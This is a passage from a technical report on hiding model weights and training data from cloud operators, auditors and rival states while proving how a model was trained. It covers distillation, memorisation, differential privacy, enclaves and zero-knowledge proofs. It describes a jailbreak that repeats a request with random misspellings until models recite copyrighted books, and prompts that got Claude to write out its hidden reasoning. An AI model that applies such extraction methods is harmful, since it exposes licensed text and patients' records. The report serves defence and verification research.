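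Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, disputed the accusation against Alibaba in June. He told Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, that distillation is a common industry technique and that the allegations were meant to hold back Chinese AI. Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic's logs are good evidence of how much the companies collected, but weaker evidence of how much their models gained, because only the companies could measure the gain by training the same models without the copied answers.

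Anthropic also tried to keep Claude's detailed reasoning secret, because it makes especially good training text. The API returned a coded reference to the reasoning, which customers could send back in later requests but could not read. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions, and got Claude to write the reasoning out in full. This worked because Claude could read the encoded reasoning and could be prompted to repeat it.

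### Recovering the training text

A model can memorise passages of its training text and reproduce them. This is the most serious risk for the medical developer, because the text belongs to a licensor and some of it may describe patients.

In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book and told it to continue the text exactly. Two models complied. For the others, they used a simple jailbreak (a way around a model's refusals) that repeats the request with random misspellings and odd characters until one version works. After that, they kept asking the model to continue. The table shows their results for the first Harry Potter book.

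| Model | Versions of the request tried | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No jailbreak needed | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No jailbreak needed | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, and the longest, from Gemini, ran to 9,070 words. They used different settings for each model, so the table doesn't rank the models by risk. As a check, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and extracted nothing.

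The attacker needed only an account, the first sentence or two of the text, and a few dollars. But Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that another model had memorised heavily, according to an earlier study, and most of their attempts recovered no more than 10 per cent of a book. A famous novel probably appears in the training data many times, in full copies and in quotations. A licensed journal article that appears only once or twice in the medical model's training data is much safer. The developer can test this before launch by giving the model the first sentence of each article and checking whether it reproduces the text that follows.

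Recovered text also proves to outsiders that the developer used it. Membership inference may be enough to harm a patient, but Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that it can't give a court reliable evidence. To estimate how often the test would wrongly indicate that a developer used the disputed text, somebody would have to train the same model without that text, and outsiders can't do that. A long word-for-word passage avoids this problem because a model would almost never produce one by chance.

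Zhang and colleagues also describe how a licensor could detect that a model was trained on its text. Before selling the text, the licensor inserts a random nine-digit number. Later, it checks how the probability the model assigns to that number ranks among the billion possibilities. If the model was not trained on the text, the chance that the number ranks in the top 1,000 is at most one in a million. The test could therefore reveal which catalogue a developer had licensed, even if no passage ever leaked.

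### When the developer publishes the weights

If the medical developer published its weights, its commitment would no longer need to hide them. The commitment would still have to be binding, so that the public could check that the file they downloaded is the one covered by the proof of training. An ordinary hash of the file would be enough, without the salt that keeps people from confirming guesses about hidden contents.

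The commitment to the data still has to be hiding, and the data is at greater risk than before. An attacker with the weights can run the model on their own machine, with no account bans, output filters, request limits or logs. They can see every score and test as many guesses about a patient's record as their computing power allows. A limit of a few dozen audits doesn't stop them, because they don't need the auditor or the developer. They can also choose how the model picks its words, for example by using beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once and which commercial APIs generally don't offer. According to Ahmed and colleagues, an earlier team used beam search to reproduce the whole first Harry Potter book, almost word for word, from the open-weight model Llama 3.1 70B.

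Earlier checkpoints can still leak training data after a developer publishes the final weights. Each one carries traces of recent training text, so an attacker who compared two neighbouring checkpoints could learn which records the developer used between them. A proof of training for an open-weight model therefore has to hide the checkpoints as well as the data.

A company that runs its own model can add a filter when someone discovers a new attack. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't withdraw them once thousands of people have downloaded them, so it has to deal with memorisation before release.

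### Limiting what the model returns

Companies can restrict what their APIs return, watch for suspicious patterns, or make the answers less useful for training. These defences work poorly against copying, because any answer good enough for a customer is also useful training text. *Watermark Basins* (2026) notes that copiers spread their requests over many accounts and resellers so that no account looks suspicious. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) recommends subtly altering the answers to suspected copiers. This could harm honest customers who are wrongly suspected, and in medicine a worse answer could be dangerous.

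Filters meant to stop models from reciting text work somewhat better, but are easy to get around. Claude stopped refusing when Ahmed and colleagues limited each reply to 250 tokens. GPT-4.1 refused to go past the first chapter of a book, but sometimes agreed to the same request later. The researchers told the companies about the problem in September 2025, and 90 days later the method still worked on some systems. All four models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

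### Changing how the developer trains

A model is more likely to memorise text that appears many times in its training data, so the easiest way to reduce memorisation is to remove duplicates. Before training, the developer compares the records and keeps one copy of each. It also has to look for near-copies, such as the same patient's note with a different header. This makes leaks less likely, but a model can still memorise a record that appears only once.

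Differential privacy does provide a guarantee. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let M be the training procedure, which includes random noise. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

where δ is a tiny allowance for failure. Put simply, the developer could have ended up with almost the same model without the record. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

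The usual method is DP-SGD, a modified form of ordinary training. At each step, the developer:

1. picks a random batch of records and computes a separate gradient for each one,
2. shrinks any gradient that is longer than a fixed limit,
3. adds up the gradients, adds random noise in proportion to that limit, and uses the result to update the weights.

The limit keeps any single record from moving the weights far, and the noise hides the small movement that remains. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) explains that the usual analysis assumes an attacker who knows both candidate datasets and the noise level, and only has to work out which one the developer used. The guarantee therefore holds even if the weights become public, however many tests the attacker runs on them.

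Suppose a patient's nine-digit number appears in one record. A model trained without that record would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the number. With ε = 8, training on the record can multiply that chance by at most e^8, or about 3,000, which raises it to about three in a million, plus δ. The same ε gives much weaker protection against membership inference. An attacker who started with even odds that the record was in the data could, in the worst case, become 99.97 per cent sure. With ε = 1, they could become at most about 73 per cent sure.

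Repeated records weaken the guarantee of differential privacy. If five notes describe the same patient, an ε of 8 per note becomes 40 for the patient, which is practically no guarantee. The developer should therefore remove duplicates first and treat all of a patient's notes as one record. Differential privacy also does not stop distillation, because the model's skill comes from many records together.

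Google has trained a language model, VaultGemma, in this way despite the loss of accuracy, but *PAC to the Future* (2026) argues that differential privacy becomes less useful at large scale. The medical developer would need noise only during its own fine-tuning, because the public starting model existed before the developer used any of the licensed text. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) also lists adding noise to each answer instead of during training, but that can't protect an open-weight model because anyone who runs it can leave the noise out.

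### Proving that the training was private

An ordinary proof of training hides the training text from the auditor but doesn't limit what the model can reveal. The medical developer could prove that it trained on the licensed text without the auditor learning anything about any patient, and the model could still output a patient's note to a customer. The proof would remain valid and zero-knowledge, because it only protects what the developer sends to the auditor.

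A proof of differentially private training shows that the weights can reveal little about any one record. This protects patients' privacy from customers, from anyone who steals the weights, from the public if the developer releases them, and from an auditor who tests the model. A hospital could ask for such a proof before sharing its records, and could check it without seeing the other hospitals' data. Confidential-DPproof already provides such proofs, but only for models far smaller than the medical model.

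The proof still has to be zero-knowledge, because otherwise its messages could reveal what the noise in the weights is supposed to hide. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) describes a scheme in which the developer hides the data and the intermediate weights from the verifier, so that what the verifier receives does not break the privacy guarantee. The noise also has to be part of the witness (the proof's secret input), because anyone who learned it could subtract it from the weights.

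## Keeping weights and data from a rival state that checks the claim

The medical developer's auditor works under a contract, and a court can punish it for leaking. Suppose instead two rival governments agree to limit how they train powerful AI models, and each insists on checking the other. Both can spend as much on spying as the strongest attackers on RAND's scale, and no court has power over them. They may also cheat during the check, whereas Liang and colleagues' proofs only have to keep secrets from an auditor who follows the procedure.

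Each government would target the other's most capable models and the methods behind them, not a 13-billion-weight medical model. It would also want to know the location and size of the other's data centres, which show how large a model the other could train and which buildings to infiltrate. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a government might one day guard its AI code as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. Each side may also distrust chips from the other's companies, since the other state could alter them.

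Zero-knowledge proofs would suit parties that trust each other so little, but proving a frontier training run would take far more computation than the run. The main alternative is to repeat a small part of the training at a site that both sides help guard.

### From a saved checkpoint to a pass or fail

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard University, proposed a scheme to detect any forbidden training run above a certain size without showing the verifier the model, data or code. Many later proposals build on this scheme.

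In this scheme, an international body first compiles a directory of AI chips and their owners by tracking chips from the factory. The verifier learns how many chips the prover has, and so how large a training run it could complete in a given time. The prover has to reveal its chip count because it could otherwise train on chips that the verifier didn't know about.

During training, special firmware (the basic software built into a chip) freezes each chip at random moments and copies the weights in its memory. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each copy holds only a slice of the weights, called a shard. The chip stores a hash of the shard, and the prover keeps the shard itself. The timing has to be random because a prover who knew when the next copy was due could swap in other weights first. In Shavit's example, the firmware copies each chip's weights about once every ten days.

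The prover also saves a transcript of the run, which consists of the code and settings, the training data in the order it was used, and regular checkpoints. Saving it reveals nothing more to the verifier, but the prover must keep this archive of its most valuable secrets until the inspection is over, and a spy could steal it.

The prover then sends the verifier hashes of the shards and the transcript, with one hash for each checkpoint and each piece of training data. The verifier can count the hashes to estimate the size of the dataset. The prover may also have to state how far the weights moved between checkpoints, to help the verifier decide where to look. The prover must do this for every run on the chips the verifier samples, including small experiments, because the hash of a shard does not show how big the model was. A rival could therefore learn a lot about a laboratory's work from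 the hashes alone, and even more if the prover did not salt each piece of data.

Next, an inspector takes a random sample of chips, confirms each one's serial number, reads the stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering. Inspectors can come to the data centre, where they would also see its layout and equipment, or the prover can remove the storage drives and send the servers to a neutral site. Shavit calculates that, for a stock of 100,000 NVIDIA H100s, sampling about 770 chips a year would give the verifier a 90 per cent chance of catching a training run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. A rival would therefore handle less than 1 per cent of the chips each year.

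The verifier then picks parts of the transcript to test, such as two neighbouring checkpoints and the data between them. The prover learns which parts the verifier chose but can no longer change them, because it has already sent the hashes.

The test takes place in a neutral cluster with no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage. The verifier supplies the hashes and the prover supplies the files. The cluster confirms that the two match, loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the shard that the inspected chip recorded. The prover passes if

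‖ω′ − ω‖ ≤ ε

where ω is the recorded shard, ω′ is the same slice of the recomputed weights, the bars measure the distance between them, and ε allows for small rounding differences between chips. The cluster can also check whether the run followed the agreed rules, for example by testing the finished model for a banned ability. The verifier receives only a pass or a fail.

This last step works less well if the verifier is hostile. Shavit suggests that verifiers keep some of their tests secret so that a cheating prover can't prepare for them, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity. But a rival that writes its own secret tests can test for whatever it likes, as ZKAudit's auditor can, and could learn something about the recipe from each pass or fail.

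A failure also starts an investigation that would put the prover under pressure to show more, and Shavit treats a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt. A rival might therefore welcome a false failure. The two governments could agree on the test programs in advance and keep only the choice of checkpoints and data secret. A cheating prover would then know the tests but not which checkpoints and data the verifier would choose, and an honest prover would know what the answer reveals.

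### Guarding the neutral cluster

Shavit would let a trusted third party run the neutral cluster, but rivals such as the United States and China might not agree on one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, proposes dividing the job. The verifier supplies, guards and operates the computers, so it can trust their results. The prover controls the outer room. It blocks wires and radio signals, with a large metal cage if necessary, makes sure the screens show only what they should, and stops the operators from taking storage devices out.

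The prover does not have to trust the verifier's chips under this arrangement, because even a chip with a hidden transmitter could not send a signal out of a well-shielded room. But the prover should not let the computers leave afterwards, since a rival's intelligence service could have built them to keep a copy of the weights or data. The verifier might also bribe a guard, though Baker and colleagues point out that the prover already runs this risk in its own data centres.

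The prover can also limit how much data leaves the room. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing text, points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), Anthropic already limits outgoing data to protect its weights. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for hardware that enforces such a limit, so that the limit holds even if nobody notices the theft. It adds that this works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave.

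A neutral cluster meets this condition easily because its output is a verdict. Sending a one-terabyte model over a line that carries 1,000 bits a second would take about 250 years, but sending a ten-page description of how the developer trained it would take about four minutes. Limiting how much data can leave therefore protects the weights but not the training method, so the prover also has to read what leaves. Baker and colleagues note that this is easier if the prover knows which tests the verifier will run, because it can then predict part of the output.

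People can memorize a training recipe and take it with them. Inspectors at nuclear sites always have an escort from the host country, and a similar escort could stop an operator from looking at files, but inspectors would still remember any code their job required them to read. Scher and Thiergart suggest staff who live at the site and have limited contact with home. This could work for a few months, but the inspectors would eventually go home with what they had learned.

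### How long the options would take to build

Scher and Thiergart estimated how feasible each measure is and how long it would take to design and implement. "High" feasibility means they knew of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means the measure needs some innovation, but fewer than 200 experts could probably manage it in a year. The table lists their estimates alongside what the verifier would see.

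| Measure | What the verifier sees | Feasibility | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a full transcript of each training run | Nothing until a check | High | Under 1 year |
| Chips that log shards of the weights | Hashes | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Proving that a transcript produced the logged shards | Pass or fail | Medium | 1–3 years |
| Rerunning parts of a training run | Pass or fail | Medium | 1–5 years |
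| A data centre that both sides trust | Only the agreed output | Medium | 1–6 years |
| Enclaves for testing finished models | Test results | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Keeping weights inside the data centre that trained them | Where the model runs | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Inspectors who read the code | The training methods | Medium | 1–2 years |
| Slow links between small groups of chips | Cabling and layout | High | 1–2 years |

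Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these figures and call their assumptions very optimistic. They assume that governments care about the problem as much as the United States cared about terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some measures depend on others. Rerunning part of a training run in secret needs a data centre that both sides trust, so it could take as long as the six years they allow for the data centre. Nobody had yet found an efficient test that reliably catches a faked transcript.

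The last row avoids most of these problems. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while a few dozen can run a finished one. If inspectors made sure that groups of, say, 128 chips had only slow connections to the outside, those chips could answer users' questions but not take part efficiently in a large training run. The inspectors would look at cables and switches and would not need to see any code. This method can show that a forbidden run did not happen, but not what data went into a permitted one. Better ways of training across slow links would weaken the method.

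Later proposals still rely heavily on people. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, four include some kind of cryptographic proof of training, and three include rerunning declared work. One of those three, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is a draft treaty that requires owners to switch off their chips if inspectors can't otherwise be sure what the chips are doing. Inspectors then keep confirming that the chips are off. This is the most private check, because a chip without power reveals nothing about anybody's model, but the owner loses the use of its chips.

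Baker and colleagues describe six separate ways to verify an agreement. Three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and ordinary espionage, which need little new technology and no access to the weights, though an employee could give away training methods in an interview. The technical methods were less advanced in July 2025. The paper still listed small, jointly secured clusters as something that had to be built, and Baker and colleagues judged that a determined state could probably get around the chip-based checks until research had made substantial progress.

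*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that hashes everything that enters or leaves a data centre, instead of logging what each chip does. The verifier receives only the hashes. It can later challenge some of them, and the prover then has to send the matching data to a private facility that repeats the work.

The hashes travel to the verifier as light in an optical fibre. A passive splitter, which divides the light without electronics, gives the prover an identical copy, so the prover can check that nothing else is leaving. Either side could hide a message in the random numbers that some steps need, so each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. The device has no processor that both governments must trust.

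Cankaya and colleagues also worked out how a verifier could abuse the hashes. Many AI services send an answer one token at a time. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, each message has only 200,000 possible values, so the verifier could guess it as easily as an unsalted record. In their worst case, one specialised chip could recover any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They recommend sending at least ten tokens at a time or covering many messages with each hash. The parts already exist, but as of June 2026 nobody had demonstrated the whole device.

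### Warheads and information barriers

Arms inspectors have faced similar problems for decades. *If you can't trust then verify* describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying any container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. The inspectors could ignore anything smaller, so the factory kept most of its secrets. A limit on outgoing data also relies on size.

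Warheads are harder to check than missiles because measuring a warhead's radiation can reveal secrets about what it contains and how its parts are arranged. Arms-control researchers therefore developed the information barrier, a sealed device that takes the measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and shows only a green or a red light. The neutral cluster likewise checks training files and reports only whether they pass. Both systems are hard to trust, because the host fears that the equipment secretly records what it examines, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to give a passing result.

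In *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston describe a way to avoid recording the secret at all. The inspector wants to know whether a test object matches a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps one that the inspector picked at random from a deployed missile. Shining neutrons through an object onto a grid of detectors would show whether it matched, but would also produce a picture of the design. In simplified form, the protocol works like this:

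1. The host works out how many neutrons a genuine warhead would send to each detector. If the number for a detector is n, the host secretly loads that detector with N − n counts beforehand, where N is a total that both sides know.
2. The host prepares two such sets of detectors. The inspector decides at random which set goes behind the genuine warhead and which goes behind the test object.
3. The two sides shine neutrons through both objects, and the inspector reads the detectors.

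Suppose N is 1,000. A detector that would receive 300 neutrons from a genuine warhead starts at 700, and one that would receive 50 starts at 950. Every detector ends at about 1,000, so the inspector sees a uniform image. If a fake sends 400 neutrons to the first detector, that detector reads about 1,100. The host could preload one set of detectors to match the fake, but the inspector would put that set behind the genuine warhead half the time. After ten rounds, the host's chance of escaping detection would be about one in a thousand.

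Neutron counts vary randomly, and the amount of variation could reveal n. The host therefore gives the starting counts the same kind of random variation, so that the final readings vary equally everywhere. The detectors are tubes in which neutrons leave visible bubbles, so neither side has to trust the other's electronics. The optical splitter in Cankaya and colleagues' device serves a similar purpose, since both sides can understand a beam of light.

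The protocol doesn't transfer well to AI training. It compares two objects that are both present, but a training claim is about a run that happened months earlier, and there is no trusted run to compare it with. The verifier has to repeat part of the calculation, which only advanced chips can do. Those chips need the actual weights and data, so the secret has to exist in readable form inside the machine, a risk the bubble detectors avoid.

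A state that learned the design of a rival's warhead would still need plutonium or enriched uranium and a factory to build one, while a state that copied a model's weights could use them the same day. Inspectors can't count copies of a file the way they count missiles, so under AI agreements they usually count chips. The chips do mostly ordinary commercial work, so inspectors would enter buildings full of private companies' data. Nuclear inspectors have also had decades to refine their methods.

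### Better chips or a sealed building

Some researchers think enclaves could become good enough for two rival states to trust. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that techniques for computing on private data could let the United States and China check each other without giving up their secrets. An enclave could check continuously without a foreign inspector having to enter the building. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) uses enclaves to protect both sides' secrets in a safety audit. Each participant checks the attestation for itself, so nobody has to accept another's verdict. Shavit adds that open-source designs for the part of the chip that holds the keys would let a suspicious government look for back doors.

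Baker and colleagues attribute the obstacles partly to cost and habit. Chip companies compete on speed and rarely ask outside experts to attack their designs. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security features of this kind. Hardware flaws are usually permanent, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could withstand a well-resourced state. After their report came out, researchers extracted attestation keys with equipment costing under $1,000, which strengthens the reason for doubt.

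If an enclave in the prover's building is broken, the prover can forge the result, but the verifier still can't reach the weights. If the enclave is in the verifier's building, the verifier can steal them. An agreement that relied on today's enclaves would therefore be much safer for the prover if the machines stayed on its own soil, but the verifier would then have little reason to trust the results.

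The other view is that governments should rely on an isolated building. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, proposes a system in which confidential data never leaves the monitored site, even in encrypted form. This rule makes sense against a rival state, which could store an encrypted file for years and wait for somebody to steal the key or break the cipher. The system would work with existing AI hardware and need no newly designed technology.

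*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from MIRI, an American research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, argues against both treating enclaves as a cure for every problem of trust and dismissing them as useless for a treaty. Better chips may eventually make remote checks between rivals possible. For the next few years, though, the isolated building looks more realistic, because each government can inspect a wall, a cable or a guard rota with methods it already has. The building would need staff, equipment and considerable political goodwill, and the verifier could check only samples of the work.

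Neither route hides the data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, and that the buildings housing 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips had been located from public sources alone. A government that declared its largest sites would often confirm what its rival already knew. Smaller sites are easier to hide, so declaring them would reveal more.

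## Which tool keeps out which observer, alone and combined

The medical developer has to hide its weights and licensed text from the cloud company that runs the machines and from the auditor that checks the claim. An enclave hides them from the cloud company as long as the chip's keys stay secret. A zero-knowledge proof hides them from the auditor, but not from whoever runs the computer that makes the proof. The grid below shows what each tool does on its own, with weights and text in one row because both tools treat them alike.

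| | Cloud company | Auditor | Rival state | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Enclave:** weights and text | Hidden while the chip's keys hold | Hidden: the attestation contains only hashes | Hidden, unless it works through the cloud company | Hidden, apart from what the model's answers reveal |
| **Enclave:** recipe | Hidden if the script arrives encrypted | Visible: the auditor has to read the code behind the hash | Could steal the auditor's copy of the code | Hidden |
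| **Enclave:** size and timing | Visible: it rents out the machines | Partly visible: each chip signs its own report | Visible in the cloud company's records | Hidden |
| **Proof:** weights and text | Visible if it runs the training or the prover | Hidden by zero knowledge | Could steal them from the same machines | Hidden, apart from what the model's answers reveal |
| **Proof:** recipe | Visible, for the same reason | Partly visible: the statement gives the architecture and training rule | Could steal it from the same machines | Same as the auditor, if the developer publishes the proof |
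| **Proof:** size and timing | Visible: it rents out the machines | Visible unless the developer pads the run | Visible in the proof or the cloud company's records | Same as the auditor, if the developer publishes the proof |

A rival state usually has no access of its own, so its entries depend on whom it can hack, bribe or command. The public column is nearly the same for each tool, because neither limits what the finished model's answers reveal.

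Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues explain in *Confidential Computing Proofs* that an attestation hides the secret inputs because the chip measures the program before they arrive. The measurement therefore can't contain information about them. The program then reads the secrets, checks the claim, and requests a signed report from the chip only if the check succeeds. All six researchers work at Microsoft, which rents out enclaves, but they acknowledge that such a report is only as trustworthy as the hardware.

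A hacker who takes over a rented prover can read the secrets it holds but can't use it to fake a claim. *Prezta* (2026), a design for controlling access to computer systems, lets phones and other weak devices hand the proving to a cloud service. A hacker who took over that service could read a log of access attempts but couldn't let anybody in, because they couldn't forge a proof. If the medical developer rented a prover in the same way, a hacker who took it over would get the developer's weights and text.

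### Running the prover inside an enclave

The developer can close that gap by running the prover in an enclave. The prover gets the keys to the checkpoints and the text through key release, makes the proof inside the enclave and sends it out. A valid proof is convincing whichever machine made it, so the auditor can check it as usual and ignore the attestation, and only the developer has to trust the chip.

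This already exists for ordinary computer programs. In *Upgrading the Succinct Prover Network*, Lee announced that the company Succinct was running its prover, SP1, inside NVIDIA H200 GPUs in confidential mode. Lee calls the service ready for production, but Succinct's documentation describes a private beta for enterprise customers. The customer Lee features is a cryptocurrency exchange that hides its traders' orders.

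The enclave adds little to proving time. Zhou (2025), in *Performance Benchmark*, measured SP1 on one H200 and found that the slowdown from the enclave fell below 20 per cent as jobs got longer. Succinct paid for the test, and Zhou's employer, Phala, supplies the GPUs. A 20 per cent slowdown would extend the medical developer's 18 days of proving for a LoRA job to about 22.

The real figure could be higher. Zhou attributes most of the slowdown to encrypted transfers between the processor and the GPU, and a prover that handles a language model one layer at a time probably makes many such transfers. A longer job also gives the cloud company more time to attack the machine while the secrets are inside it.

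### An enclave that audits the model and releases a verdict

Where a proof would take too long, an enclave can do the checking itself. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system of this kind for safety tests:

1. The enclave starts from a public image and sends out an attestation with a fresh public key.
2. The developer and the auditor both check the attestation. The developer encrypts its model with the public key, and the auditor does the same with its test questions and scoring code.
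3. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox (a sealed-off part of the program) and produces a single result.
4. The chip signs a report containing hashes of the model, the test and the result, which goes into a public log.

Unlike a zero-knowledge proof of a model's score, this hides the test from the developer, so the auditor can use the same questions again.

Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Their enclaves could not use a GPU, so they shrank the weights to 4 bits each and ran the model on CPUs. It produced 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens a second at $0.12 on a GPU outside an enclave. The cost was 48 times higher mostly because the model ran without a GPU, while the enclave itself roughly doubled the cost. They expect a version on confidential GPUs to cost perhaps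 five times as much as one on ordinary GPUs.

The prototype also doesn't protect against the cloud operator, the observer that matters most to the medical developer. It runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which rely on Amazon's hypervisor for isolation, so everyone involved has to trust Amazon, the operator. The design would work on Intel's or AMD's chips, where the operator and the chip maker are different companies.

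Because the developer can't read the auditor's encrypted scoring code, a hostile auditor could also use it to pack a few of the weights into the score. The public image, which both sides can inspect, should therefore reduce the output to a pass or a fail, so that each run releases at most one bit.

Schnabl and colleagues test a finished model, so the auditor learns nothing about the text it was trained on. To check the medical claim, the enclave would have to repeat logged training steps. Jin and colleagues' method comes closest, but the training itself still runs on unprotected chips.

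Enclaves could also hide the training code from the auditor. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes that one enclave compile the secret source code and attest which program it produced, while another runs automatic checks on the same code and attests the results. By matching the hashes in the two attestations, the auditor learns that the running program came from code that passed the checks, without seeing the code. The medical developer could use this to show that its training script opens only files on the licensor's list.

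Imamura's prototype runs a security scanner on a Python script inside an Intel enclave, and the paper only sketches how to apply the idea to a language model's weights. An automatic scan can miss things that a human reader would notice. The developer could also run many audits and show only the favourable ones, so the auditor should decide in advance which checks and settings it requires.

### A proof that an attestation exists

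An attestation identifies the chip and the program, so an auditor who collected reports for a year could count the developer's machines and see when the developer changed its code. Russinovich and colleagues warn that several recipients could pool their reports to track one device across services.

The developer can keep the report secret as the witness and prove that it contains the verdict "pass", that its signature traces back to the chip maker, that nobody has revoked the chip, and that the measurement is on a given list of approved programs. The auditor sees the list and the verdict but not which program or chip produced the verdict. Somebody the auditor trusts still has to approve the programs on the list, perhaps with Imamura's method.

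The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on the size of the model, because the proof covers only signatures and hashes. Russinovich and colleagues describe a comparable task, proving possession of a valid chain of web certificates. It takes about 3 million equations, which recent systems could prove in one to two minutes.

zkVerify (2025), a company that checks proofs for blockchains, describes developers already wrapping attestations in zero-knowledge proofs. They do it because checking a raw attestation on a blockchain is expensive, so secrecy isn't the aim. Intel has long had a signature scheme that hides which chip signed a report. A simpler idea is to give every chip the same signing key, but as *Confidential Computing across Edge-to-Cloud for Machine Learning* (2023) notes, one stolen key would then ruin the whole scheme.

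Hiding the chip's identity makes a stolen key harder to notice. An auditor who saw a thousand reports from one chip would suspect theft, but would see nothing unusual in a thousand anonymous proofs. The statement being proved could also require the chip to be on a register of machines in known data centres. This check is fast when the report is visible, and *TEE Anchor* measured about 5 milliseconds for its version on Intel chips. It would take longer inside a zero-knowledge proof.

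### Splitting the work among several companies

Encryption and enclaves both leave one machine holding the whole secret. Secret sharing avoids this by splitting each number into random pieces. To share the value 7 among three servers, the developer could hand out 4, 9 and 5, which add up to 18, and 18 is 7 modulo 11. Any two pieces are consistent with every possible value, so two servers that pool their pieces learn nothing about it.

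Servers that each hold pieces of two secret numbers can add them without communicating, because each adds its own pieces. To multiply them, the servers have to exchange messages, and a language model's computation is mostly multiplication. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) puts the overhead of computing on split or encrypted numbers at 100 to 10,000 times normal. *SecDVA* (2026), a design for markets in training data, judges training a large model on split numbers to be impractical when two parties share the work and either might cheat. The developer would therefore train elsewhere and split only the proving or the audit.

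Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Collaborative zk-SNARK and Its Application to Efficient Proof Outsourcing*, split the proving among 128 servers. For a calculation of about 17 million elementary operations, the servers took 8 seconds with one proof system, 21 times faster than the more than 2 minutes a single machine took. With another proof system, they took 4 minutes, 24 times faster than a single machine's 1.5 hours. Splitting the work therefore used five or six times as much machine time. A single weight matrix in the medical model would need about 800 times as many operations as this calculation if the prover handled each multiplication separately, although the system also supports the sumcheck method, which avoids most of them.

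The secrets stay hidden only if well under half of the servers pool their pieces. Liu and colleagues pack several secrets into each set of pieces to save work, and every extra secret lowers the limit by one server. If all 128 servers are in one cloud company's data centre, the company can pool the pieces itself, so the developer has to spread the servers over companies unlikely to cooperate.

Liu and colleagues also assume that every server follows the instructions. Garg, Goel and colleagues (2025) show in *Malicious Security in Collaborative zk-SNARKs* that a dishonest server can change its pieces so that the joint witness is invalid. The resulting proof may leak the other parties' inputs, because zero knowledge protects only a witness that makes the statement true. They show that the usual methods for catching cheats are unsafe here unless modified, but prove that several widely used proof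 systems need no extra checks during proving if most servers are honest.

*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents Arc, a system that splits an audit among a group of computers. The owners of the data and the model give the computers pieces of both, and the computers jointly run an agreed audit and reveal only its result. They must make sure that the pieces belong to the committed data, but unlike a single enclave, none of them can look at the data to check.

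Arc treats the secret numbers, say 3, 1 and 4, as the coefficients of a polynomial. Once the owner has committed to them, the computers pick a random point, say 2, and jointly calculate 3 × 2 + 1 × 4 + 4 × 8 = 42. They can do this without exchanging messages because they only add and multiply by public numbers. The owner also adds a secret random number, say 5, so the computers reveal 47 and learn nothing from it. The owner then proves that its commitments give the same total, which different numbers would almost certainly not do. Lycklama and colleagues report that this check is up to 10,000 times faster than earlier ones.

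Arc also restricts auditors to agreed audit functions and to predictions the model actually made. ZKAudit lacks this restriction. An attacker could still learn something from the questions Arc permits, and Lycklama and colleagues advise choosing them carefully.

The next grid fills in the auditor's and cloud company's entries for these designs.

| Design | Weights and text: cloud company | Weights and text: auditor | Recipe: auditor | Size of the run: auditor |
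|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prover inside an enclave | Hidden while the chip's keys hold | Hidden by zero knowledge | Partly visible in the statement | Visible unless padded |
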